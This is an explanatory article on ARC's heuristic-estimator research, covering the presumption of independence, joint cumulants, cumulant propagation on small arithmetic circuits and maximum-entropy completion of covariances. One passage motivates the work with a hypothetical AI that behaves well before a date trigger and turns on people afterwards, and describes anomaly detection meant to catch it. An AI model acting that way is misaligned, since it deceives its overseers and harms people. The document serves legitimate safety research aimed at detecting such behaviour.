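# Explaining a neural network by the correlations an estimator tracks

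## Heuristic estimators, the presumption of independence, and cumulants

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, sums the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats these steps layer after layer until it reaches an output. If we run it on many inputs and the outputs average 0.98, we know the average but not why it is 0.98 instead of 0.5. The explanation must lie in the weights and in how the inputs vary, because nothing else enters the calculation.

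The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, has been looking for a mathematical form for such an answer. Its starting point is Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The idea is to predict the average by calculating forwards from the inputs, making a default guess wherever exact calculation is infeasible. Whatever information corrects those guesses counts as the explanation.

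### The presumption of independence

The default guess comes from ordinary mathematical practice. The standard example is estimating how many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, lie below some large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N (ln is the natural logarithm), and the same holds for x + 2. Calculating the probability that both are prime is extremely hard, so Christiano and colleagues, following a 2012 account by the mathematician Terence Tao, multiply the two probabilities. That gives 1/ln² N for each x, and so about N/ln² N pairs. The rule predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

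Under the presumption of independence, a heuristic estimator that has no information about how X and Y are related estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average, or expected value, of X. It drops this estimate as soon as someone points out a relation.

Sometimes the guess is completely wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts N/ln² N pairs of primes, but one of any two neighbouring integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes the known corrections are milder. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3 for one integer x in three, where independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together, the corrections raise the first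 guess by about 30%.

No one can be sure that the list of corrections is complete. Proving that there is no further relation between the two events is much harder than presuming that there is none, as we do in the heuristic estimate. The heuristic argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two takes a few lines. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) reports that by September 2026 mathematicians and AI systems had got as far as proving that infinitely many pairs lie at most 186 apart.

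The presumption of independence also works on physical processes, where its use is closer to how one would apply it to a network. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 frictionless billiard balls that start on the left half of a table, each moving in a random direction. Describing the table at any moment takes 60 numbers, and their joint distribution soon becomes too complicated to track. If one treats the balls as independent, one only has to track the distribution of four numbers, the position and velocity of a single ball. The calculation then predicts that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side. It misses the case where all the balls start out moving nearly parallel to the centre line in separate lanes, so that they never collide and never cross the line. This case is very unlikely, but over long times it accounts for most of the remaining bias towards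 the left.

### What a heuristic estimator is

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". The estimator, written Ẽ, is an efficient algorithm that takes a formal expression for a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns one number, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), as a best guess at X. An argument π is information that the estimator can use to revise its guess. Unlike a verifier, the estimator always gives an answer, even when it has no arguments. It must also be able to combine arguments. If one person points out the effect of parity on twin primes and another points out the effect of division by 3, the estimate should reflect both.

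Some very poor estimators satisfy the bare definition. One example accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives 1/2 for each. Exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the products sum to 1, but the estimates sum to 2. Estimating A and B as 1/2 each and presuming independence gives 1/4 for each product, and these estimates sum to 1.

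The 2022 paper therefore sets further requirements. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a weighted sum should be the weighted sum of the estimates. For every proof that X is at least zero, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering relevant ones, should not change the estimate. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY should be the product of their estimates. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all of these properties.

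### Deducing an average and sampling it

Nothing so far rules out an estimator that runs the calculation on random inputs and averages the results, which is Monte Carlo sampling. ARC wants to set that method aside because it doesn't explain the result, even when it is accurate. Consider a circuit, meaning a calculation made of elementary gates, that outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, its average output is almost certainly close to 1. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is more convincing than a heuristic estimate would be, since sampling cannot overlook a key consideration. The runs also make it clear that there is some reason for all those ones, but they don't reveal what it is. The results would have been the same if someone had first scrambled the circuit cryptographically, so that nobody could read anything from its structure.

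The paper calls sampling inductive because it uses the outputs to infer that some unidentified feature of the circuit is producing them. A deductive estimate works forward from the circuit's definition to its average output. ARC has more recently called this kind of estimate "mechanistic".

Deductive and inductive reasoning can give very different estimates. Suppose S is a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, each with a default guess of zero, and someone computes 1,000 terms at random and finds that every one equals 7. A deductive estimator adds 7,000 to its estimate of S and keeps its guess of zero for the other terms, because it doesn't treat the sample as evidence about them. An inductive reasoner infers that the other terms are probably 7 too and estimates S at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. The inductive estimate is the far better bet, but it relies on a regularity that nobody has found in the definition of the terms.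 The deductive estimator will not reach it without an argument for why the terms equal 7.

Chance is not what distinguishes sampling from deductive estimation, since a program could choose its 1,000 test inputs by a fixed, random-looking rule and explain no more than if it chose them at random. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define the distinction. They rely on an analogy with cause and effect, in which a circuit's structure causes its outputs, and on the common experience that a short proof, once understood, feels like an explanation. The claim that a deductive estimate explains anything is therefore an intuition, though a fairly widespread one.

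Deduction also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the intuition. The hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 output bits, and presuming that these bits are unbiased and independent directly gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for an all-zero output. Sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell that probability from 2⁻⁵¹². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compare the two approaches to ways of computing a definite integral. One can approximate an integral by evaluating the function at random points, but using a closed formula, where one exists, takes much less computation.

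### Why ARC wants explanations of this kind

ARC is concerned about models whose honesty developers cannot check from the outputs. In a 2023 interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, ARC's Mark Xu described an AI that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and turns on people afterwards. If training stops at day 40, every output is good. But an explanation of the good behaviour would have to include the fact that the date check always came out the same way, and developers could then watch for the day when it doesn't. ARC's proposals for detecting unusual mechanisms on single inputs build on this idea. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement, the organisation's executive director puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%. ARC's alternative requires that explaining what a trained network does be not much harder than training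 it was. The director considers this less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

The explanations are meant for algorithms rather than people. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so long as an algorithm can compute a good estimate from it. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture about how good that estimate can be. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places the approach between interpretability research, which aims at human understanding, and formal verification, which requires certainty. Giving up certainty can make estimates more accurate. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a small model that picks the largest of k numbers. Other researchers had proved lower bounds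 on its accuracy. ARC roughly followed the outline of one of those proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds had.

### Joint cumulants

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. Calculations such as neural networks combine many quantities, so an estimator needs a similar measure for three or more. Christiano and colleagues use joint cumulants, a standard tool in statistics. The joint cumulant of X₁, …, Xₙ is a number, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ). Its order is n, the number of variables, counting repetitions.

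The definition goes through averages of products. List every way of dividing the n variables into groups, including the division that puts them all in one group. For each division, multiply the cumulants of its groups together. The results must add up to the average of the whole product:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₙ] = Σ ∏ κ(variables in the group)

Here the sum Σ runs over all the divisions, and the product ∏ runs over the groups in each. Only the division with a single group involves a cumulant of order n. The others involve only lower-order cumulants, so one can solve for the cumulants one order at a time.

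For a single variable there is one division, and κ(X) = E[X], the mean. For two variables there are two, which give

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + κ(X, Y).

So κ(X, Y) is the covariance, Cov(X, Y), and κ(X, X) is the variance of X. Three variables allow five divisions:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the terms that come from means and covariances. For example, let X and Y be the results of two fair coin tosses, each scored as +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three variables are independent, and all the means and covariances are zero. Yet XYZ is always 1, so E[XYZ] and κ(X, Y, Z) are both 1. An estimator that used only means and covariances would give 0 for E[XYZ].

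The later cases rely on three properties of cumulants.

- **They are linear in each argument.** For constants a and b, κ(aX + bW, Y, Z) = aκ(X, Y, Z) + bκ(W, Y, Z), and likewise in every position and at every order. Wu and colleagues use this to carry cumulants through the matrix multiplications in a network.
- **They vanish when the variables split into independent groups.** If Z is independent of X and Y together, then E[XYZ] = E[XY]E[Z]. Expanding E[XY] accounts for the first two terms of the third-order formula, the covariances with Z are zero, and nothing is left over for κ(X, Y, Z).
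- **For Gaussian variables they vanish from order three up.** Jointly Gaussian variables, the many-variable version of the bell curve, are fully described by their means and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from that shape.

The second property suggests how to extend the presumption of independence beyond pairs. If X and Y are independent, then every cumulant that involves both of them and no other variable is zero, including those with repetitions, such as κ(X, X, Y). For bounded variables the converse also holds, so the condition is equivalent to independence. (Zero covariance is a weaker condition. If X is a standard Gaussian and Y = X², the covariance is zero, but κ(X, X, Y) = 2.) Christiano and colleagues extend the cumulant condition to any number of variables, saying that X₁, …, Xₙ have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant involving all of them,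 and no others, is zero.

With n = 2, this presumption is ordinary independence. With n = 3, the variables can be related in pairs, and we presume only that no further relationship links all three. The means and covariances are then enough to give a guess for E[XYZ]. A joint Gaussian distribution would give the same guess, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with those means and covariances, so using it assumes the least. Christiano and colleagues defend zero as a default that is better than nothing, but they don't think it is the right one in general.

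They propose letting the argument π be a list of cumulants of intermediate quantities in the calculation. The estimator works from the inputs to the output, computing each cumulant on the list from the ones before it. Whenever it needs one that is not on the list, it uses zero. If the list contains only means, the estimator treats all the quantities as independent, and each further entry replaces a presumed zero with a calculated value. The list therefore sets out the relationships that are supposed to explain the average output, and whoever draws it up presumes that the rest do not matter.

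## A small arithmetic circuit: a list of correlations as an argument

Christiano and colleagues work out their proposal on arithmetic circuits, calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The rules are short enough to apply by hand, so a reader can see exactly how each cumulant on a list affects the estimate.

An arithmetic circuit is a sequence of wires, each holding one number. Each wire is an input zᵢ, a fixed constant, or the sum or product of two earlier wires. The last wire is the output. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the average output over this input distribution.

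### Means only

The simplest method, mean propagation, goes through the wires in order and stores an estimated mean for each. An input gets 0 and a constant gets its own value. A sum gate gets the sum of the means of the two wires that feed it, and a product gate gets the product. The rule for sums introduces no error, since the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but the rule for products relies on the presumption of independence.

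A small arithmetic circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the product of s = z₁ + z₂ and t = 1 + z₂. The means of s and t are 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the output's mean as 0 × 1 = 0, but the true mean is 1. The product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The first three terms have mean 0, and z₂² has mean 1 because z₂ has mean 0 and variance 1.

The estimate is wrong because z₂ is part of both factors. Both s and t tend to be high when z₂ is high and low when it is low, which raises the average of their product.

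Mean propagation can do worse than an estimator that returns 0 for every circuit. For example, the product (1 + z)(1 − z) has mean 1 − 1 = 0, but mean propagation gives 1. Christiano and colleagues expect mean propagation to do better than always guessing 0 on typical circuits, but they have no precise version of that claim to prove.

### Adding covariances

Covariance propagation also stores the variance of every wire and the covariance of every pair of wires. At each new gate, it calculates the gate's mean, variance and covariance with each earlier wire. In the table, A and B are the gate's two input wires, and W is any earlier wire.

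| Quantity | Gate computes A + B | Gate computes AB |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[A] + E[B] | E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B) |
| Covariance with W | Cov(A, W) + Cov(B, W) | E[B]Cov(A, W) + E[A]Cov(B, W) |
| Variance | Var(A) + 2Cov(A, B) + Var(B) | Var(A)Var(B) + Cov(A, B)² + E[B]²Var(A) + E[A]²Var(B) + 2E[A]E[B]Cov(A, B) |

If the values for the earlier wires are correct, everything in the sum column is exact, and so is the mean of a product. The covariance of AB with W is a guess, because it depends on how A, B and W all vary together, and the method has stored only means and covariances. Christiano and colleagues estimate it by treating the wires as jointly Gaussian, which amounts to setting κ(A, B, W) to zero. The formula for the variance of AB relies on the same assumption to set third- and fourth-order cumulants to zero.

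In the example, suppose that the circuit computes t before s. The missing 1 then reaches the output in four steps:

1. Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1, because this is the variance of an input.
2. Cov(t, z₂) = Cov(1, z₂) + Cov(z₂, z₂) = 0 + 1 = 1.
3. Cov(s, t) = Cov(z₁, t) + Cov(z₂, t) = 0 + 1 = 1.
4. E[st] = E[s]E[t] + Cov(s, t) = 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They report, without giving figures, that its estimates were often much more reasonable than those from means alone.

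### Choosing which pairs to track

This circuit has six wires: z₁, z₂, the constant 1, t, s and the output. That makes 21 variances and covariances, and the calculation above needed three of them. In a circuit with n gates, computing them all takes time proportional to n². Sparse covariance propagation saves time by computing only the pairs in a set π and using zero wherever a rule calls for any other pair. Here the argument is

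π = {(z₂, z₂), (t, z₂), (s, t)}.

With this list the estimate is 1. If we delete any one of the three pairs, it goes back to 0. Without (z₂, z₂), step 2 adds 0 to 0. Without (t, z₂), the same happens in step 3. Without (s, t), the last step has no covariance to add to the product of the means. Adding other pairs doesn't change the estimate. For example, z₁ has variance 1 and covariance 1 with s, but no step in computing the output's mean uses either number.

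The estimator combines arguments by taking the union of their lists, so repeating or reordering the arguments has no effect. Suppose one person supplies (z₂, z₂) and (t, z₂), and another supplies (s, t). Each list alone gives an estimate of 0, but together they give 1. An argument that doesn't change the estimate on its own may therefore change it when combined with another.

The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit plus the number of distinct pairs on the lists. As the lists grow to include every pair, the estimate approaches the one from full covariance propagation, which may itself be wrong.

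A list also depends on how the circuit is written. If s came before t, the algorithm would expand t in Cov(s, t) to get Cov(s, 1) + Cov(s, z₂). It would then need the pair (s, z₂) instead of (t, z₂), and the list above would give 0.

### A relation that no pair reveals

For some circuits, even a complete set of covariances isn't enough. Suppose a circuit computes y = z₁z₂, then w = yz₁, and outputs wz₂. The output equals z₁²z₂², so its average is 1 × 1 = 1. But z₁, z₂ and y all have mean 0, and the covariance between any two of them is 0. Covariance propagation therefore calculates Cov(w, z₂) as 0 and estimates the output's average as 0.

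The relation it misses is between the signs of z₁, z₂ and y. The wire y is positive when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so the product of all three is never negative. This is the coin-toss example with Gaussian variables instead of coins. The third-order cumulant κ(z₁, y, z₂) is 1, and an estimator that tracks this cumulant can recover the answer with five entries.

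| Entry | How the estimator gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ(z₁, z₁) | variance of an input | 1 |
| κ(z₂, z₂) | variance of an input | 1 |
| κ(z₁, y, z₂) | κ(z₁, z₁) × κ(z₂, z₂), plus terms equal to zero | 1 |
| κ(w, z₂) | κ(z₁, y, z₂), plus terms equal to zero | 1 |
| κ(output) | κ(w, z₂) + κ(w)κ(z₂) | 1 |

Covariance propagation also gets the variance of w wrong, giving 1 instead of 3, because the Gaussian formula leaves out a fourth-order cumulant equal to 2. If we add one more gate that subtracts 1 from the output, the true average becomes 0 but covariance propagation returns −1, which is worse than guessing 0 with no method. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are easy to construct.

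A different circuit for the same polynomial needs no correlations above order two. If it first computes z₁² and z₂² and then multiplies them, the two variances give each square a mean of 1, and the product of the means is 1. So a list of correlations explains the average output of one circuit, and another circuit that computes the same function may need a different list.

### Cumulant propagation

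The general method takes a set π of tuples of any length, each listing the wires whose joint cumulant the estimator should track. Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for it in Algorithm 1.

The algorithm first rearranges each tuple so that its latest wire comes first. It then sorts the tuples, putting those made of early wires before those made of late ones, and sets every listed cumulant to zero. Finally, it goes through the list once, replacing each tuple's latest wire with whatever feeds that wire. In the rules below, "the rest" means the other wires in the tuple.

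- **Constant c.** The cumulant is c if there is nothing else in the tuple, and 0 otherwise.
- **Input.** The cumulant is 1 if the tuple consists of that same input twice, and 0 otherwise.
- **Sum A + B.** The cumulant is κ(A, the rest) + κ(B, the rest).
- **Product AB.** Start with κ(A, B, the rest). Then, for every way of dividing the rest into two groups, either of which may be empty, add κ(A, first group) × κ(B, second group).

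Each cumulant on the right-hand side comes earlier in the sorted order, so if it is on the list, the algorithm has already computed it. The algorithm uses 0 for any cumulant not on the list. At the end, it returns the mean of the last wire.

The printed pseudocode has two slips. It puts A in both factors of the product rule, but the second factor should contain B. It also checks the number of tuples on the list when it should check the length of a tuple.

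For a tuple containing AB and one other wire W, the product rule gives κ(A, B, W) + E[B]Cov(A, W) + E[A]Cov(B, W), which is the earlier covariance formula with the third-order term restored. The two methods compute variances differently. Covariance propagation gives the variance of y = z₁z₂ as Var(z₁)Var(z₂) = 1, while Algorithm 1 computes it from κ(z₁, z₂, y) and so returns 0 if the list contains only pairs.

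As printed, the product rule sums about 2ʳ⁻¹ terms for a tuple of length r. Christiano and colleagues note that skipping the terms equal to zero reduces the total running time to roughly the square of the number of tuples on the list.

Being selective matters much more at high orders. For covariances, a short list reduces the computation from about n² to about n, a saving that is often unnecessary. But a circuit with 1,000 wires has about 500,000 different cumulants of order two, 167 million of order three and 42 billion of order four. High orders are also hard to avoid, because the product rule replaces one wire with two, so each multiplication can raise the order by one. Squaring a single input 20 times in a row leads to a cumulant with 524,288 copies of z². Christiano and colleagues point out that at very high orders, choosing a small set of tuples can reduce the running time from exponential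 to polynomial. They found that tracking higher cumulants kept improving their estimates, though they report no experiments on this either.

### In what sense the list is an explanation

The list contains the names of wires and no numbers. The estimator calculates every value from the circuit, so someone who wants the estimate to be 1 cannot write 1 into the argument. They have to find cumulants that let the estimator calculate a 1 at the output from the inputs. For the first circuit, the listed cumulants connect the average to the variance of z₂ through two sums that both contain z₂.

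We can use this to predict how changes would affect the average. If z₂ had variance 4, the average output would be 4. Changing the variance of z₁, or replacing the constant 1 with 5, would leave the average at 1. Someone who had only estimated the average by sampling would have to sample again after each change. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues value proofs partly because a proof that a circuit always outputs 1 also shows how one could alter the circuit without losing that property.

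The estimator treats every cumulant missing from the list as zero. Some of these are zero, such as Cov(z₁, z₂), but the list omits others only because the calculation never needs them. For example, the variance of t is 1. If it were 0, the covariance of t with z₂ could not be 1. The false zero does no harm here, but a calculation that uses one can produce an absurd estimate, such as a negative average for a square. In a 2024 overview of its research, ARC accepts that some explanations may not correspond to any probability distribution over a network's internal values.

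An estimate can be accurate even when the list behind it gives the wrong explanation. Suppose the first circuit also subtracts z₃², which averages 1 as well, so the true average becomes 0. An empty list also gives an estimate of 0, because the two contributions it omits cancel.

### What deleting an entry shows

Deleting an entry from the list of correlations can show that a particular calculation needs it, but in general the drop in the estimate doesn't measure the entry's share of the result. In a circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₁ + z₂), the average is 2, and each input contributes 1 through its variance. Deleting the variance of z₁ from a full list lowers the estimate to 1, so in this case the drop equals that variance's contribution. In a circuit for z₁²z₂², the two variances multiply, and deleting either one lowers the estimate from 1 to 0. Each variance then seems responsible for the whole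 average, and the two drops add up to 2.

ARC hopes to use deletions to tell whether a trained model is behaving for the usual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts the readings of a camera and a pressure plate guarding a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has inferred about the world.) In the training data, the sensors agree because both respond to the diamond. Variation in whether the diamond is safe produces a covariance between the sensors, just as the variance of z₂ produced a covariance between s and t. A robber who tampers with both sensors can also make them agree, through a separate chain.

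Given an explanation π of the agreement, one could look for a smaller explanation π′ that keeps only some parts of π. If some π′ still accounts for nearly all of the effect in training but not for the readings on a new input, the method flags that input as possibly abnormal. ARC points out that choosing π′ has to be like "picking out terms from a sum". If π′ could exclude any cases at all, some π′ would always fail on the new input, and the test would flag every input. ARC expects that real explanations won't divide as cleanly as a sum, and the z₁²z₂² circuit suggests the same.

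ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and the second often fires 100 steps after the first. In ARC's imagined figures, gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and a pattern called an acorn accounts for the remaining 0.01%. If scientists require an explanation to cover 99.9% of the correlation, one that leaves out acorns is enough, and they can flag any pair of firings that an acorn caused.

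It also isn't obvious what it would mean for a correlation to be present in a single run, since a correlation is a property of many runs. ARC thinks one can make sense of this for cumulant propagation, but doesn't know how far the approach extends to other kinds of heuristic argument.

### Lists that nobody could read

Scientists could read the argument about gliders and recognise the five-cell pattern. ARC does not require explanations in general to be understandable to people, since they are meant for algorithms. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls an explanation that people can comprehend a "significantly higher bar" than any explanation at all. Its example is the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. An argument with that many parameters would be far too long to read, but an algorithm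 might still be able to search for it while the model was training.

The hope that explanations are no larger than models is doubtful. ARC notes that the rules of the Game of Life can be written in perhaps 200 bits, while a correlation between two sensors might depend on how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves.

Algorithm 1 does not require anyone to read the list of correlations. It would process a billion tuples by the same rules as the three pairs in the first example, and one could still delete entries and see how the estimate changed.

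Christiano and colleagues offer the algorithm mainly as a concrete illustration of what a heuristic argument could look like. They do not argue that lists of cumulants are expressive enough for realistic problems, and they call their hope that similar ideas will lead to much better estimates vague and intuitive. ARC nevertheless used cumulant propagation as its working example while developing the plan for detecting abnormal behaviour.

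Researchers have not settled what form an argument should take. In 2026 an ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, described the current best guess as certain types of compression, in which a short description of how a network could have arisen serves as advice to the estimator. The researcher also wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of giving an estimator structure in this way.

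## A chain of correlated variables: what to assume about pairs left off the list

Using zero for the covariances left off a list can give an estimate that no set of random variables could satisfy. Christiano and colleagues show this with three variables, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the three variances and two covariances, Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, but not Cov(X, Z). If the circuit goes on to compute (X − 2Y + Z)², its average output is

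E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4Cov(X, Y) − 4Cov(Y, Z) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

Cumulant propagation puts in zero for the missing covariance and returns −1.2, although the average of a square cannot be negative.

The only error in the calculation is setting Cov(X, Z) to zero. X and Z are each so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. We can write X = 0.9Y + e and Z = 0.9Y + f, where e and f are the parts of X and Z that are uncorrelated with Y. Each part has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so Cov(e, f) lies between −0.19 and 0.19. Since Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 + Cov(e, f), it lies between 0.62 and 1, and the average square lies between 0.04 and 0.8.

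### Respect for proofs

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation meets all but one of their requirements for a heuristic estimator. It fails "respect for proofs", which says that if there is a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimator should be able to use it to keep the estimate from going negative. In the case where it fails, the quantity is a square, so the proof is very short.

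They would consider it a major step to find an estimator that respected even "sum-of-squares" proofs, which show that a quantity is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They also suspect a link with another fault, which is that cumulant propagation's estimate of how often a circuit of true/false gates outputs "true" can be below 0 or above 1.

One repair is to return 0 whenever the estimate is negative for a quantity that has been proved nonnegative. Christiano and colleagues call this "highly unsatisfying". It discards the information in the listed covariances. An average square of 0 would mean that X − 2Y + Z is always 0, but those covariances imply that its average square is at least 0.04.

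It also breaks linearity, the requirement that the estimate of a sum be the sum of the estimates. An estimate of 0 for (X − 2Y + Z)² implies that Cov(X, Z) is 0.6, but the estimate of 2 for (X + Z)², which needs no repair, implies that Cov(X, Z) is 0.

Another option is to ignore the calculations that cause trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, and the estimator knows only that Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. Cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1. Ignoring the covariances would return the estimate to the product of the means, which is 0, even though they are a good reason to expect a positive answer. Christiano and colleagues worry that an estimator that ignored such reasons would end up ignoring nearly everything.

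### Two defaults for a missing covariance

A better repair is to change the default. Among all the distributions with the listed variances and covariances, one can take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is most random, and read the missing covariance from it. For the three variables this gives

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81,

so the average square is −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. The estimate of a square can no longer be negative, because it is now an average over a distribution that exists. Christiano and colleagues think it quite likely that 0.81 is the "right" guess here.

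For Gaussian variables, entropy rises with the determinant of the covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. In this example the determinant is 0.0361 − (Cov(X, Z) − 0.81)², which is largest when Cov(X, Z) = 0.81. Cov(X, Z) cannot be zero, because the determinant would then be −0.62 and a covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant.

Both defaults presume some kind of independence. For jointly Gaussian variables, as Uhler (2017), in *Gaussian Graphical Models*, explains, a zero in the covariance matrix means that two variables are independent outright. A zero in the inverse of that matrix means that they are independent given all the others. With 0.81 filled in, the inverse matrix is 1/0.19 times

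| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Y | −0.9 | 1.81 | −0.9 |
| Z | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |

The entries for the unlisted pair, X and Z, are now zero. Cumulant propagation assumes that X and Z are uncorrelated, which the listed covariances rule out. Maximum entropy assumes only that they have no connection except through Y, meaning that Cov(e, f) = 0.

The statistician Arthur Dempster proposed this rule in "Covariance selection" (1972). Ferrante and Pavon describe his reasoning in *Matrix Completion by the Principle of Parsimony* (2010). The entries of the inverse covariance matrix are the natural parameters of a Gaussian distribution, so a simple model should set to zero every entry that the known covariances don't require. Dempster showed that if at least one valid covariance matrix with a positive determinant matches the known entries, exactly one such matrix has zeros in its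 inverse at all the unknown positions, and it is the one with the highest entropy. Ferrante and Pavon acknowledge that setting the unknown covariances to zero may seem more natural at first. Keane and Corso describe Dempster's full procedure as a series of maximum-entropy hypotheses with more and more constraints, which is much like adding entries to a list.

The maximum-entropy guess isn't always closer to the truth than zero. In the first circuit of the previous section, s = z₁ + z₂ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with each input. If the list includes these numbers but not Cov(z₁, z₂), the maximum-entropy guess for it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5. The inputs are independent, so the true covariance is 0. The listed covariances can be the same whether two variables both depend on a third or the third depends on both of them, but only the first arrangement by itself makes the two covary. An estimator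 with the maximum-entropy default would need the pair (z₁, z₂) on its list just to record that its covariance is zero.

### A longer chain

Christiano and colleagues extend the example to a chain of five variables, y₁ to y₅, each with variance 1. The list includes the covariance of each neighbouring pair, again 0.9, and leaves out the other six pairs. The task is to estimate the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. Setting the missing covariances to zero gives an estimate of 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. Maximum entropy gives variables k steps apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ, so the missing values are 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and the estimate becomes about 1.06.

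The error from assuming zero for the unlisted pairs grows with the length of the chain. For 100 variables with alternating signs, the estimate is −78.2 using zeros and about 5.8 using maximum entropy.

Filling in all the missing pairs would take time proportional to the square of the chain's length, which the short list was supposed to avoid. But Christiano and colleagues point out that computing the maximum-entropy estimate of the variance takes only linear time. One can add the variables one by one and keep two numbers, the variance of the sum so far and the sum's covariance with the latest variable. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so multiplying that covariance by 0.9 gives the sum's covariance with the next variable. For example, y₁ − y₂ has covariance 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 with y₂, and therefore −0.09 with y₃.

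| Variable added | Its covariance with the sum so far | Variance of the new sum |
|---|---|---|
| −y₂ | 0.9 | 1 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.2 |
| +y₃ | −0.09 | 0.2 − 0.18 + 1 = 1.02 |
| −y₄ | 0.819 | 1.02 − 1.638 + 1 = 0.382 |
| +y₅ | −0.1629 | 0.382 − 0.3258 + 1 = 1.0562 |

### When the gaps can be filled, and at what cost

We can draw the list as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between two dots if the list includes their covariance. The method in the table works whenever the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops.

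Loops cause two problems. The first is that the listed values may be inconsistent with each other. Uhler gives the example of four variables in a ring, each with variance 1, where the covariances between neighbors are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. Each value is possible on its own, but no covariance matrix contains all four. If three links in a row are 0.9, the variables at the two ends must have a covariance of at least 0.216, so it cannot be −0.9.

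This cannot happen if the drawing is "chordal", meaning that every loop of four or more dots has a line joining two dots that are not neighbours on the loop. In a chordal drawing, if every group of variables whose covariances are all on the list has a valid covariance matrix, so does the whole set. For any drawing that is not chordal, some values pass this check but still don't fit together. *Geometric Mean of Partial Positive Definite Matrices with Missing Entries* (2018) attributes the result for chordal drawings to Grone, Johnson, Sá and Wolkowicz.

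The second problem is the amount of computation. If the graph is chordal, the missing values can be filled in one at a time, in an order that keeps the graph chordal, choosing each value to maximise a determinant. *A Fully Sparse Implementation of a Primal-Dual Interior-Point Potential Reduction Method* gives an explicit formula, due to Fukuda and colleagues, that writes the completed matrix as a product of sparse matrices. The formula takes little computation as long as the groups of variables whose pairs are all listed are small. For other graphs, the answer has to be approximated iteratively, and Speed and Kiiveri (1986), in *Gaussian Markov Distributions over Finite Graphs*, proved that two such procedures converge. According to *Operator systems for tolerance relations on finite sets* (2022), no general test is known for which values are compatible when the graph isn't chordal.

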